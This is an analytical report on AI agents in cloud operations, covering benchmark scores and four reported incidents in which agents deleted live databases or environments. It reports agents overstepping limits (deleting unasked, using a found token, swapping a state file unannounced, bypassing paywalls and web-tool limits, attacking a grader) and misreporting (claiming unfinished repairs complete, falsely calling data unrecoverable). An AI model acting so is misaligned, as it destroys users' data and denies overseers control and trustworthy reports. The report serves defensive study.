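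A script does the same thing each time without tiring or skipping steps, which is an advantage because skipped procedures are the most common human failing in Uptime's survey. But it catches only the problems someone wrote checks for. If its input is wrong, it applies the error to every target at full speed. If its logic has a rare flaw, as at DynamoDB, it may work well until an unusual delay exposes the flaw. The Uptime Institute (2026) notes that more automation can bring different classes of problems.

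A lower error rate need not mean less harm. Suppose people fail once in 1,000 changes and each failure takes down one application, while a script fails once in 5,000 changes and takes down fifty. Over 5,000 changes, people take down five applications and the script takes down fifty, even though the script fails a fifth as often. An agent's error rate will also need to be weighed with the damage each failure causes. This will be harder to assess because an agent's behavior can vary like a person's while it acts as fast as a script.

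Human and automated failures are also harder to separate than the surveys suggest. In the S3 outage, a person gave a tool the wrong number. At Atlassian, people gave a script the wrong list, which other people had approved and an interface accepted. The DynamoDB flaw was in code that people had designed. An analyst could reasonably classify the Atlassian accident as human error, bad software or poor change management, and each choice would shift the percentages in a survey like Uptime's.

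### The safeguards that followed

AWS, GitLab and Atlassian mostly responded by limiting the damage any one mistake could do, and relied little on asking people to be more careful. After the S3 outage, AWS changed its tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a system below its minimum capacity. After the DynamoDB outage, it switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer (a device that spreads traffic across servers) may remove when health checks fail, and a throttle that slows incoming work as a queue grows. A rate limit gives someone time to notice a wrong command. At one deletion a minute, Atlassian's script would have removed eight or nine sites before the first complaint arrived.

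Atlassian concentrated on deletion, promising that all deletions would first pass through a recoverable stage, with a staged rollout and a tested way to reverse them. In an update that November, Atlassian (2022) said it had cut the number of services that could delete anything and was building a 14-day delay. During the delay, a site is suspended, and its administrators see a notice and can ask for it back. Suspension still interrupts the customer's work, but reversing it should be far quicker than rebuilding a site from backups.

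Staged rollout, which applies a change to a few targets and waits before continuing, is probably the best known of these measures, but the Atlassian accident shows a weakness in it. The company started with 30 sites. A small first stage catches errors in the script, but catches errors in the input only if later stages use input from the same source. Pausing after the first few deletions of the second run would have revealed the mistake.

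GitLab chose to focus on recovering from mistakes rather than blocking dangerous commands. It planned clearer labels on each machine's command line, hourly copies of the database, automatic tests that backups could be restored, and a named owner for the safety of data. It decided against blocking commands because each block protects against one mistake, while a good backup also covers broken disks and mistakes nobody has thought of. AWS's minimum-capacity rule does block a dangerous outcome, which suits cases where that outcome is easy to define in advance.

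The companies announced most of these measures within weeks or months of the accidents, too early to know how well they would work. Most of the measures have the advantage of applying to a command no matter who sends it. A minimum-capacity rule, for example, prevents an engineer, a script or an AI agent from removing too much capacity, provided that all three have to go through the tool that enforces it.

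## How accurate and how fast are AI agents at operations work?

To end an outage, an agent has to notice the fault, find its cause, choose a repair, and carry it out without causing new damage. Agents do much better at the early steps than at the last ones. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents about sixty overlapping faults in an hour. The highest-scoring agent linked 78% of the faults to the alerts they had set off and traced 49% to their source, but it repaired fewer than 2% in time.

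An accuracy figure for an agent means little unless you know which step it describes. Most such figures come from benchmarks, which are standard tests. Researchers run them on copies of real software because no company would break its live systems hundreds of times to test an agent.

### How researchers break a system on purpose

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, set agents 90 problems in applications that run on Kubernetes, software that spreads an application's parts across many machines and restarts the parts that crash. One problem runs like this:

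1. The benchmark starts a working application, such as a hotel booking site, and sends it simulated customer traffic.
2. It introduces a fault. It might give one service the wrong network port, or make a disk return read errors.
3. In some runs it adds noise, meaning small unrelated disturbances that clear up by themselves, such as a brief network delay.
4. The agent reads logs and measurements, runs commands, and submits a written diagnosis.
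5. The agent repairs the system and reports that it has finished. A program then checks whether the fault has gone and the application is healthy.

A language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about whether it names the right component and correctly describes the fault and its extent. A human expert agreed with this grader on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

Such tests are easy to get wrong. Kubernetes may repair an injected fault before the agent starts work, so *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) verifies each fault first and rejects a case after three failed corrections. Agents can also pass without repairing anything. Clark and colleagues point out that on ITBench, an older benchmark, a script that kept restarting the application's parts could clear the alert in 8 of 18 repair problems without fixing the defect.

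*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest grading. Its 20 tasks are built around three business applications. After the agent stops, the benchmark keeps customer traffic running for three minutes and measures errors and delays. It also restarts the repaired service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts, and checks that the agent left protected data alone and changed nothing outside the task's permitted scope. A repair must pass every check. In an early version, an agent found a flaw that let it run its own commands on the part of the system that did the grading.

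### The latest scores

In 2025, Jha (2025), in *ITBench*, reported that agents resolved 11.4% of the operations scenarios. Scores have risen a lot since then, although each benchmark has its own faults and its own idea of success:

| Step | Test | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause in recorded data | Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), May | Claude Opus 4.7, 47%; GPT-5.5, 46% |
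| Finding the cause in a running system | Clark and colleagues, May | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, 73%; Codex with GPT-5.4, 70% |
| Repairing a running system | Clark and colleagues, May | Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, 79%; Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, 76% |
| Repairing it durably and within limits | Fu and colleagues, October | GPT-6 Astra, 59%; Claude Opus 5.5, 54%; Claude Fable 5.1, 44% |
| Repairing many overlapping faults in time | Tian and colleagues, September | No agent above 2.4% |

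Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents, and Stratus is a research agent for operations work. Each October figure is a model's average across several settings for how long it reasons. GPT-6 Astra reached about 64% at its best setting. With only three attempts per task at each setting, its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 may be due to chance.

Newer models did clearly better on the same October tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 59%, compared with 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5. Longer reasoning helped far less, as moving from the lowest reasoning setting to the highest raised the pooled pass rate from 39% to 44% and more than doubled the cost of an attempt.

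The scoring explains some of the gap between the 47% for recorded data and the 73% for a running system. Artificial Analysis gives a diagnosis no credit if it misses one of several causes, and deducts marks for each component it wrongly names as a cause. Investigating for longer didn't help on this test. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%, because models that keep looking tend to blame side effects as well.

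Agents also look more accurate when they are tested on familiar faults. Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 61% of runs on problems that Clark and colleagues carried over from older benchmarks, but in only 28% on new kinds of failure. When a disk returned intermittent read errors, neither Claude Code nor Stratus ever found the cause. They blamed the application's error handling and never proposed checking the disk. Noise lowered the diagnosis score of every agent tested, since agents tended to settle on the first thing that looked wrong.

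The 2.4% in the last row partly reflects how hard the test was. Tian and colleagues woke each agent every two minutes and gave it 110 seconds to work. On average, about six faults were active at once. Each disappeared after four to twelve minutes, whether or not anyone had repaired it, and a repair made after that scored nothing. They also kept the cost of a run under $8 and used cheaper models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. With only five faults in a run, one of the same agents handled 17% of them from alert to repair. The test shows how agents cope with a very bad hour, when a tired team would most like to hand over the work.

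Unlike most of the other tests, *SRE-Marathon* doesn't tell the agent that anything is wrong. Most agents took two and a half to six minutes to report the faults they noticed. Conventional alarms had already sounded by then, so agents in this setting mainly help by working out which alarms belong together.

### Why a correct diagnosis is not a safe repair

An engineer may reasonably assume that a convincing diagnosis comes with an equally good repair. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, using 302 staged incidents in an online shop. Each model had to name the faulty service and the type of fault, and choose an action and its target. The researchers had listed the valid repairs for each incident beforehand.

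The best model, a version of GLM that could look up similar cases, named the right service in 99.7% of incidents but chose a valid repair in 60.3%. Models with this kind of lookup chose an invalid repair for between 39.5% and 62% of the incidents they diagnosed correctly, depending on the model. In a typical error, the model identified the service affected by a DNS fault but proposed restarting it, which would interrupt customers without fixing the fault.

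These models chose one action and could not see its effect, which makes the task harder than real operations. *SREGym* uses running systems and lets agents try again. Its agents repaired 68% to 89% of the faults they diagnosed correctly and 22% to 62% of those they misdiagnosed. After a misdiagnosis, some agents recognised a symptom and applied the usual remedy without understanding the cause. Others kept changing things until the fault went away. In runs without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one. Extra attempts are harmless in a benchmark, but in a live system each one is another change that can break something.

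Fu and colleagues found that agents often spoil a repair they have already made. In 1,638 runs the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, usually within minutes, and yet only 59% of those runs passed. The other 672 failed in two main ways:

- In 340 runs the agent had made the right changes but stopped before the service recovered. A queue might still have been draining, or the fault might have left duplicate records that nobody had cleaned up.
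- In 329 runs the agent failed a safety check. In 38 of these it had repaired a limit on database connections and then raised the limit past its permitted ceiling.

Agents that stopped once a repair was complete passed 70% of the time, while those that made further changes passed 53%. Under per-action approval, an engineer would review each further change separately and could ask why a repaired system needed it. An agent with bounded autonomy would make those changes without asking, unless its limits ruled them out.

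Agents are also poor judges of whether they have finished. In tasks with more than one fault, agents made only part of the repair in 595 runs, and declared the work complete in 549 of those. IBM and UC Berkeley annotated 310 runs of an operations agent and list "hallucinating success" among the failure types they look for. An agent's report that service is restored is therefore weak evidence, and separately measuring customers' requests is much better.

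### Separating reading from writing

One response is to keep the part of an agent that investigates away from the part that makes changes. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, built such a system in March 2026 from four cooperating agents:

- The Observer plans the investigation and decides what to do next, but never touches the system.
- The Probe runs commands that only read.
- The Executor makes changes, and only with commands on an approved list. It can ask for one more check before it acts.
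- The Compressor condenses the output of the other agents' commands into summaries, which are all that the Observer sees.

A wrong guess during the investigation therefore can't change anything. The final repair can still be wrong despite this separation, because the Observer decides when the Executor acts, and a listed command can be the wrong one for the fault.

Yang and colleagues tested AOI on the 86 tasks of AIOpsLab, a benchmark that grades each step separately. They ran it on Qwen3-14B, a model small enough for a company to keep on its own machines, and compared it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simpler agent:

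| Step | AOI, average run | AOI, best of five runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a fault | 66.9% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Locating the faulty component | 27.9% | 53.6% | 53.6% |
| Explaining the cause | 7.7% | 30.8% | 15.4% |
| Repairing | 23.1% | 46.2% | 76.9% |
| All tasks | 38.6% | 66.3% | 57.0% |

The paper's headline figure of 66.3% counts a task as solved if any of five runs solved it. That is a poor guide to live operations, where nobody can attempt a repair five times on the same untouched outage and keep the best result. The average run solved 38.6% of tasks, well below the share Claude solved in its single run.

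The fairer comparison is with Stratus on the same small model, which solved 22.1% in the average run. Yang and colleagues credit AOI's gain to separating reading from writing, which lets the Observer explore freely without doing damage. This is plausible, but AOI also has a different memory and condenses its evidence differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the separation. Training the Observer on 23 tasks later raised the average score on unfamiliar tasks from 33.7% to 42.9%. The score for repairs stayed at 14.3% because the Executor, which writes the repair commands, had not been trained.

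Restricting an agent's information and tools can make it more or less accurate, depending on the system. In *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied how much of each an agent received. In a simulated cooling system for a data hall, accuracy rose from 65% to 72% when the agent started with less and got everything only if its first attempt failed its own check. In a simulated power grid, agents that had everything from the start were the most accurate. A team would therefore have to test the effect of restriction on its own systems.

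### Why the same agent succeeds once and fails the next time

A language model can choose different commands each time it meets the same fault. Over a long task, small chances of error add up. Suppose an agent has to take ten steps to repair an outage and gets each one right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that it gets all ten right is

0.95 × 0.95 × ... × 0.95 (ten times) = 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

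If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a ten-step repair about 60% of the time, although an engineer who watched any one step would think it very reliable. With twenty steps, the success rate falls to about 36%. To complete ten steps 95% of the time, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

The steps in a real repair are not independent. A wrong diagnosis can spoil every later step, so errors cluster in some runs. An agent can also notice a mistake and correct it, as Stratus did with its repeated attempts. The calculation mainly shows why a high score on single commands is weak evidence that an agent can complete a whole repair.

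AOI's results suggest that failures cluster on particular tasks. It solved 38.6% of tasks in an average run and 66.3% at least once in five runs. If every task had the same chance of success in each run, five runs would solve about 91% at least once. AOI failed 29 tasks in every run, and still failed them when Yang and colleagues changed the model or trained it. One of these was a database login fault that required knowledge of a particular installation tool. On the other 57 tasks, AOI succeeded in about 58% of runs on average.

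When an agent never repairs a particular fault, running it again wastes time, and the team should call an engineer at once. When it repairs the fault in only some runs, a few independent investigations may help, as long as they are read-only and someone compares the answers before anyone changes anything.

### Evidence from live systems

The best-known figures from real use come from the launch of AWS's operations agent in March 2026. AWS wrote that preview customers and partners reported "up to 75% lower MTTR" and 94% accuracy in finding root causes. It did not say how many incidents these figures covered, who judged whether a cause was correct, or what baseline was used to measure the time saved. The 75% is also the best result, so the typical one could be far lower.

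The customer stories in the same announcement compare the agent's times with estimates of how long the work would have taken without it. Western Governors University resolved a disruption in 28 minutes instead of "an estimated two hours", which AWS counts as a 77% improvement. Zenchef's investigation took 20 to 30 minutes instead of an estimated one to two hours by hand. The estimates may be fair, but people who have just seen a quick success are likely to remember the old way as slow, and companies rarely volunteer their failures for a launch announcement.

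AWS's agent was still read-only during the preview, so the 75% is not evidence about agents that make changes, although AWS later repeated the same figures in a guide to automated repair. The 94% does not apply to repairs either. The best rate of valid repairs that Qi and colleagues measured after a correct diagnosis was about 60%. An agent that found the cause in 94% of incidents and then chose valid repairs at that rate would do both in only 57% of incidents.

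Published research on live use also mostly covers read-only work. For *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) searched the literature on agents in network and cloud operations up to May 2026 and updated the search in August. Of the 185 works they included, only 28 directly evaluated a language model on operations work, and 13 of those 28 described a working operational system. The rest were benchmarks, frameworks and safety tests.

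Eight of the 13 systems were read-only. The other five could propose or make limited changes, and four of these had made some, mostly in test environments. None showed broad closed-loop control, in which an agent keeps making changes and checking their results by itself. No study tested the whole chain from a proposed change through an independent check to execution and rollback. Seven systems had evidence from production, and six of those were read-only.

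The review shows that companies which switch on autonomous repair have little published evidence to go by, mostly from test systems. Some companies may still be running such agents without the review capturing them because, as Bilal and colleagues acknowledge, companies often describe their agents only in engineering reports and product documents, or not at all. Microsoft already sells an agent with an autonomous mode.

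### Where the minutes go

Whether an agent's speed matters depends on which part of an outage it shortens. In *SREGym*'s runs without noise, the three agents on the stronger models took an average of two to five minutes to submit a diagnosis and six to thirteen minutes to finish a repair. The averages include each timed-out run as thirty minutes.

The following times for a night-time outage are invented, but the agents' times are in line with those measurements:

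| Stage, in minutes | Engineer alone | Agent with per-action approval | Agent acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Diagnosis | 60 | 5 | 5 |
| Waking someone and getting approval | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Repair | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Verification | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **90** | **36** | **21** |

The agent that asks for approval first saves 54 minutes, more than three-quarters of the 69 minutes saved by the agent that acts alone. Paging the engineer as soon as the alarm sounds, so that they wake up while the agent investigates, would cut the total time with approval from 36 minutes to 31. During the day, when approval takes seconds, the two agents would be almost equally fast.

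Waiting for a person matters more when diagnosis is easy or each minute of downtime is very expensive. If a payment system fails in the same way every week, engineers can find the cause quickly, and the wait for a person may take up most of the outage. A fixed script might then work better than an agent, because the right response is already known.

In AWS's guide to automated repair, AWS's agent diagnoses the fault, a coding agent writes the repair, and a developer must approve the new code before it goes live. AWS says the cycle takes minutes instead of hours, with review as the only manual step. However, a repair written at night will be delayed unless a developer is awake to review it.

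Faster diagnosis would hardly have helped in some of the worst outages. AWS's engineers found the DynamoDB fault of October 2025 after 50 minutes, but the disruption lasted about 14.5 hours because other systems were slow to recover. GitLab spent most of its 18-hour outage copying data from slow disks, which an agent could not have made faster.

Haste does the most harm during verification. A service can look healthy for a minute, then fail again when a backlog arrives or a program restarts. An agent should wait and watch the service without changing anything else, but many of the agents in *Incident-Arena* failed to do this.

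### People and agents on the same incidents

*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested human database administrators and automated systems on the same faults in running databases, using scenarios where a fault spreads and several repairs are possible. According to Fu and colleagues, the administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. The comparison covers only databases and dates from July 2026. The gap may have narrowed since then, because scores on other benchmarks have risen quickly.

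Even this comparison counts incidents, and a single incident can involve dozens of actions. *SRE-Marathon* comes closer to an error rate per action, because it records what share of an agent's changes fell outside the part of the system that the incident had affected. The share varied enormously between agents working on the same faults:

| Agent | Changes outside the affected part, with Kimi K2.5 | With GPT-5.6 Luna |
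|---|---|---|
| ReAct, a basic tool-using agent | 21.7% | 34.9% |
| Codex | 17.1% | 10.4% |
| Keep-agent, which groups alerts by fixed rules | 1.4% | 0% |
| Claude Code | 0% | 0% |

A conventional script with no language model, run on the same faults, made 2.8% of its changes outside the affected part. Depending on its design and model, an agent can therefore do much worse or somewhat better than a script on this measure. The script repaired 2.4% of the faults, and no agent clearly did better. Avoiding changes outside the affected part doesn't ensure a repair. Claude Code, for example, made no such changes but repaired nothing in time. Some agents left customers worse off than if nobody had acted, and one increased disrupted traffic by half.

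Tian and colleagues did not give engineers the same one-hour test, so there is no human figure to compare with these results. Google's survey doesn't provide a comparable one, because it counts changes that damaged a working service, while a failed run in *Incident-Arena* often means only that a broken service stayed broken. The *Incident-Arena* tasks were also chosen to be difficult. An agent that fails 40% of them could be more or less careful than an engineer at restoring a route.

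Agents diagnose problems quickly and are right often enough to be worth consulting, provided that someone checks their answers. In the one direct comparison of repairs here, people did much better than agents. None of these studies measured whether a routine change is more likely to cause damage when an agent makes it. A company could measure this on its own systems by recording every change that engineers, scripts and agents make, along with its type and whether it needed repair afterwards.

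## What went wrong when agents with cloud credentials caused damage?

Four publicly reported accidents between July 2025 and April 2026 involved AI agents working on live systems. They happened at AWS, at a small software company called PocketOS, at the teaching site DataTalks.Club and on the coding platform Replit. In three of the cases, the person who lost the data published an account. The account of the AWS case comes from anonymous employees, and AWS disputes it.

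### Kiro and the AWS cost tool

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon sells and also uses internally, make changes to a system that customers relied on. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. This account comes from four people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Financial Times, according to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's February 2026 report. Deleting and rebuilding is a common fix in test systems, where downtime matters little, but in a live system customers lose the service until the rebuild finishes.

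According to the same report, the agent had an operator's permissions and no second person had to review its changes. The Stack quotes a senior Amazon employee as telling the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon added that the event affected only one of its 39 regions, and there only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, and that no customer had asked about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also includes Amazon's statements that AI's involvement was a coincidence and that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

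Most of the two accounts fit together:

| Question | The Financial Times' sources | Amazon | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What took the service down? | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | Its reply does not describe the action | No |
| Why was that possible? | Operator-level permissions and no required review | A misconfigured role | No |
| How serious was it? | 13 hours | "Brief", one service in one region | Over the word "brief" |
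| Did a second AI-related outage hit AWS? | Yes | "Entirely false" | Yes |

The disagreement about a second outage may be narrower than it looks. The Financial Times' later article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reports Amazon's position that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both of Amazon's statements could be true if something broke inside the company and no customer noticed, but outsiders can't check whether that happened.

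The newspaper's sources describe the action that took the service down, while Amazon explains why the control plane accepted it. Both were necessary for the outage, because the control plane would have refused the deletion under a narrower role, and a less drastic repair would have done no harm even under the broad one. The misconfigured role therefore does not prove Amazon's claim that the cause was "not AI". That claim would be justified if the engineer would have given the same command without Kiro, but Amazon has published nothing on that point.

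### What Amazon changed

Amazon says it added numerous safeguards, and names one, mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a colleague must review each change, AWS has adopted per-action approval, but if a colleague only reviews the decision to give an engineer access, the engineer's agent can still delete an environment without anyone approving the deletion.

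In March 2026, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that junior and mid-level engineers in Amazon's retail business, which is separate from AWS, now needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. A briefing note seen by the Financial Times described a "trend of incidents" with a high blast radius and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics. The note did not name the incidents, so outsiders cannot tell how large a part AI played in them. Amazon called the review part of normal business.

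Requiring sign-off for AI-assisted changes makes sense only if managers believe AI adds risk. That belief is in tension with AWS's view that the tool made no difference in December, but AWS and the retail business have different managers, and the retail rule may mostly concern new code.

### PocketOS: one command and nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. It rented its database from Railway, a smaller cloud provider, and its developers worked with Cursor, a coding agent, which was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. On Friday 24 April 2026 the agent deleted the live database. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published this sequence the next day:

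1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it came across credentials that did not match.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
4. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The token also gave its holder power over everything else in the Railway account, which Crane says nobody at the company knew.
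5. The agent sent one command, `volumeDelete`. Railway's programming interface carried it out at once, with no request for confirmation.
6. The volume held live customer data. Its backups went with it, because Railway stored them in the same place.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

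Railway later recovered the newer data, which Crane's post and many articles repeating it had described as gone. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, and Tom's Hardware then reported it. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, from 6abc, reports that Crane and Railway both confirm it. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate copies off-site in case a data centre fails. The command had also made the ordinary backups look unavailable to the customer. Only Railway could reverse the deletion, and for more than 30 hours it could not tell Crane whether it would succeed.

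Crane writes that Railway offers no way to restrict a token. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit one to a single workspace or project, but admits that the creation process did not make this choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token produced the most powerful kind. By either account, a customer could easily create a token with full power without realising it.

Railway also allowed 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in its dashboard, but not one made by a program through its programming interface. This was reasonable when programs could be expected to send only commands that someone had thought through beforehand. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion. PocketOS noticed its loss within minutes, so Crane could have reversed the deletion that afternoon if the delay had already applied.

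Two safeguards on the agent's side also failed. Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live environments, and PocketOS had put its own safety rules in the project's settings. Crane does not explain how the command got past the guardrails, but the agent sent it as an ordinary web request, which a filter looking for dangerous commands could easily miss. Crane describes system prompts as "advisory, not enforcing", meaning the written rules could influence the model's choice but not block a command.

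### DataTalks.Club: a person was watching

On the night of 26 February 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club's free courses, was using the coding agent Claude Code to move another website to AWS. The agent announced the command that deleted DataTalks.Club's production database before running it, and Grigorev read the announcement. He published the story in March as *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

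Grigorev used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, which Grigorev had left on an old computer. Without that file, Terraform treated the account as empty and began to build everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates.

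While the agent was doing so, Grigorev fetched the old state file and gave it to the agent for comparison. The agent replaced the current file with the old one without Grigorev noticing, so Terraform's list now included the live course platform. The agent then reported that it could not finish the deletion one resource at a time and would run `terraform destroy`, because removing the resources through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let it go ahead. The command deleted the database, the network and the servers, along with two and a half years of students' work.

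The automatic snapshots disappeared too. Grigorev paid for faster support. AWS found a snapshot that customers could not see and restored it after 24 hours. One table held 1,943,200 rows.

Terraform normally asks for confirmation before it destroys anything, but the agent's command included an option that skips the question. A confirmation prompt might not have helped anyway, because Grigorev had already read the plan and agreed with it. The message did not mention that the agent had swapped the state file, which would have changed Grigorev's answer. Grigorev has returned the agent to read-only use. It drafts a plan, and Grigorev reviews it and runs the commands. The new setup also has deletion protection, backups outside Terraform's control, and a nightly test that restores the latest backup to a fresh database.

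Earlier that evening, the agent had recommended keeping the new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, but Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. If the two had been separate, the same `destroy` command would probably not have deleted the course platform.

### Replit: a freeze that existed only in the chat

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's agent and had told it to change nothing without permission. Lemkin recounted on X that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, then told him that the data could not be restored. He tried Replit's rollback function anyway and recovered the data.

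The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and the agent remained connected to the live database throughout. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the platform would separate development databases from live ones and offer a mode that lets the agent plan but not make changes.

### What an agent's explanation is worth

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it said that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that it had "violated every principle" it had been given. Crane presents this as a confession, and the quotation did much to make the story famous.

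An agent's explanation of the damage it caused is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model asked why it did something writes a plausible continuation of the conversation, which by then contains the rules, the command, the damage and an angry user. It has no separate log of its motives to look up. The explanation may be right, but the same model could produce an equally fluent one that was wrong. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised readers to be skeptical of the details because the chatbot had supplied some of them.

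There is reason to doubt the agent's confession. The agent quotes a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and admits to breaking it. But deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover what the agent had done. A helpful model asked to account for a disaster may well admit to more than the record supports. The error by Replit's agent could have done more harm, because Lemkin might have believed that the data was beyond recovery and stopped trying to restore it.

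An investigator can rely more on the provider's log, which records the command, the token and the time, than on the agent's later explanation. Text that the agent wrote before it acted is also more useful than that explanation, because the outcome could not have influenced it. Claude Code's remark about `terraform destroy` did not mention the state file, but it at least shows what Grigorev knew when deciding not to intervene.

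### Working around obstacles

At PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the agent ran into an obstacle and worked around it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes the same tendency in the company's own models and sorts the cases into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed tokens or fees that protected data, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web tool.

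According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* describes one case, in which Claude obtained a token, without anyone's authorisation, to query vote counts from the US state of Georgia that are normally sold for a fee. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, and then found it marked as spam in their records.

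Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, and the ones it describes are not failed cloud repairs. But the behaviour resembles what happened at PocketOS. An agent that needs a token for a paid database and obtains one has taken much the same step as an agent that needs a Railway token and finds one in an unrelated file.

Training this away is difficult because operations work needs some persistence. A good agent tries again or finds another route when a command fails because a server is slow, but stops when it fails because someone has withheld permission. Both failures can reach the agent as an error message, and it has to infer the cause. PocketOS's mismatched credential could have been a typo or a deliberate barrier.

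Anthropic is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Without that access, an agent that still looks for a way around its restrictions can't reach live websites.

### The four accidents compared

None of the owners used this report's names for oversight levels, so the middle rows of the table are an interpretation:

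| | AWS (December 2025) | PocketOS (April 2026) | DataTalks.Club (February 2026) | Replit (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Credentials** | An engineer's role, broader than expected | A token for web domains that the agent found | Grigorev's own | The platform's connection to the live database |
| **Intended oversight** | Unclear; Kiro asks first by default | Bounded autonomy, in the test environment | Bounded autonomy, for duplicates only | Read-only, during the freeze |
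| **Actual oversight** | Unattended autonomy, by the Financial Times' account | Unattended autonomy | Informal plan approval: Grigorev read the proposal and did not object | Unattended autonomy |
| **Reversible?** | Service returned, reportedly after 13 hours | Yes, but only by Railway | Yes, but only by AWS, after 24 hours | Yes, by rollback |
| **What failed to stop it** | The role's limits; no required second reviewer | Written rules, Cursor's guardrails, the token's scope, an interface without a delay | A human reader; a confirmation step that the command skipped | An instruction in the chat |
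| **What limited the harm** | The agent changed one service in one region | Off-site copies | A snapshot that AWS had kept | Replit's rollback function |

In all four cases the credentials allowed the action, so the systems that received the commands accepted them. Most of the intended limits were unwritten expectations or text that the agent read. A company can turn such limits into permissions when it sets up the agent's identity.

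The recoveries also depended a good deal on luck. Neither Crane nor Grigorev knew that a usable copy existed, and both had believed their ordinary backups would survive the loss of the database. Before a team judges an action reversible because backups exist, it should check that the action does not also delete them.

### Could any tool or person have done the same?

Amazon argues that the December outage could have happened with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". Other incidents largely support this. GitLab lost its database and Atlassian lost its customers' sites without any AI involvement. Railway's interface would have accepted the same request from a person who held the same token. Anyone who ran `terraform destroy` with Grigorev's old state file would have deleted the same database.

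But Amazon's argument concerns what was possible, and a company that is about to give an agent an engineer's role needs to know what is likely. Suppose that a role allows its holder to delete a live environment. An engineer with the role makes that mistake once in 10,000 tasks, and an agent makes it once in 500. Over 2,000 tasks a year, the company can expect

2,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2 outages with the engineer, and 2,000 ÷ 500 = 4 outages with the agent.

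These rates are invented, and the agent's could also be the lower one. Amazon's statement would be true either way. If the company removes the permission to delete, both rates fall to zero, so Amazon's diagnosis is useful for preventing a repeat, but it is little evidence of whether Kiro made the outage more likely.

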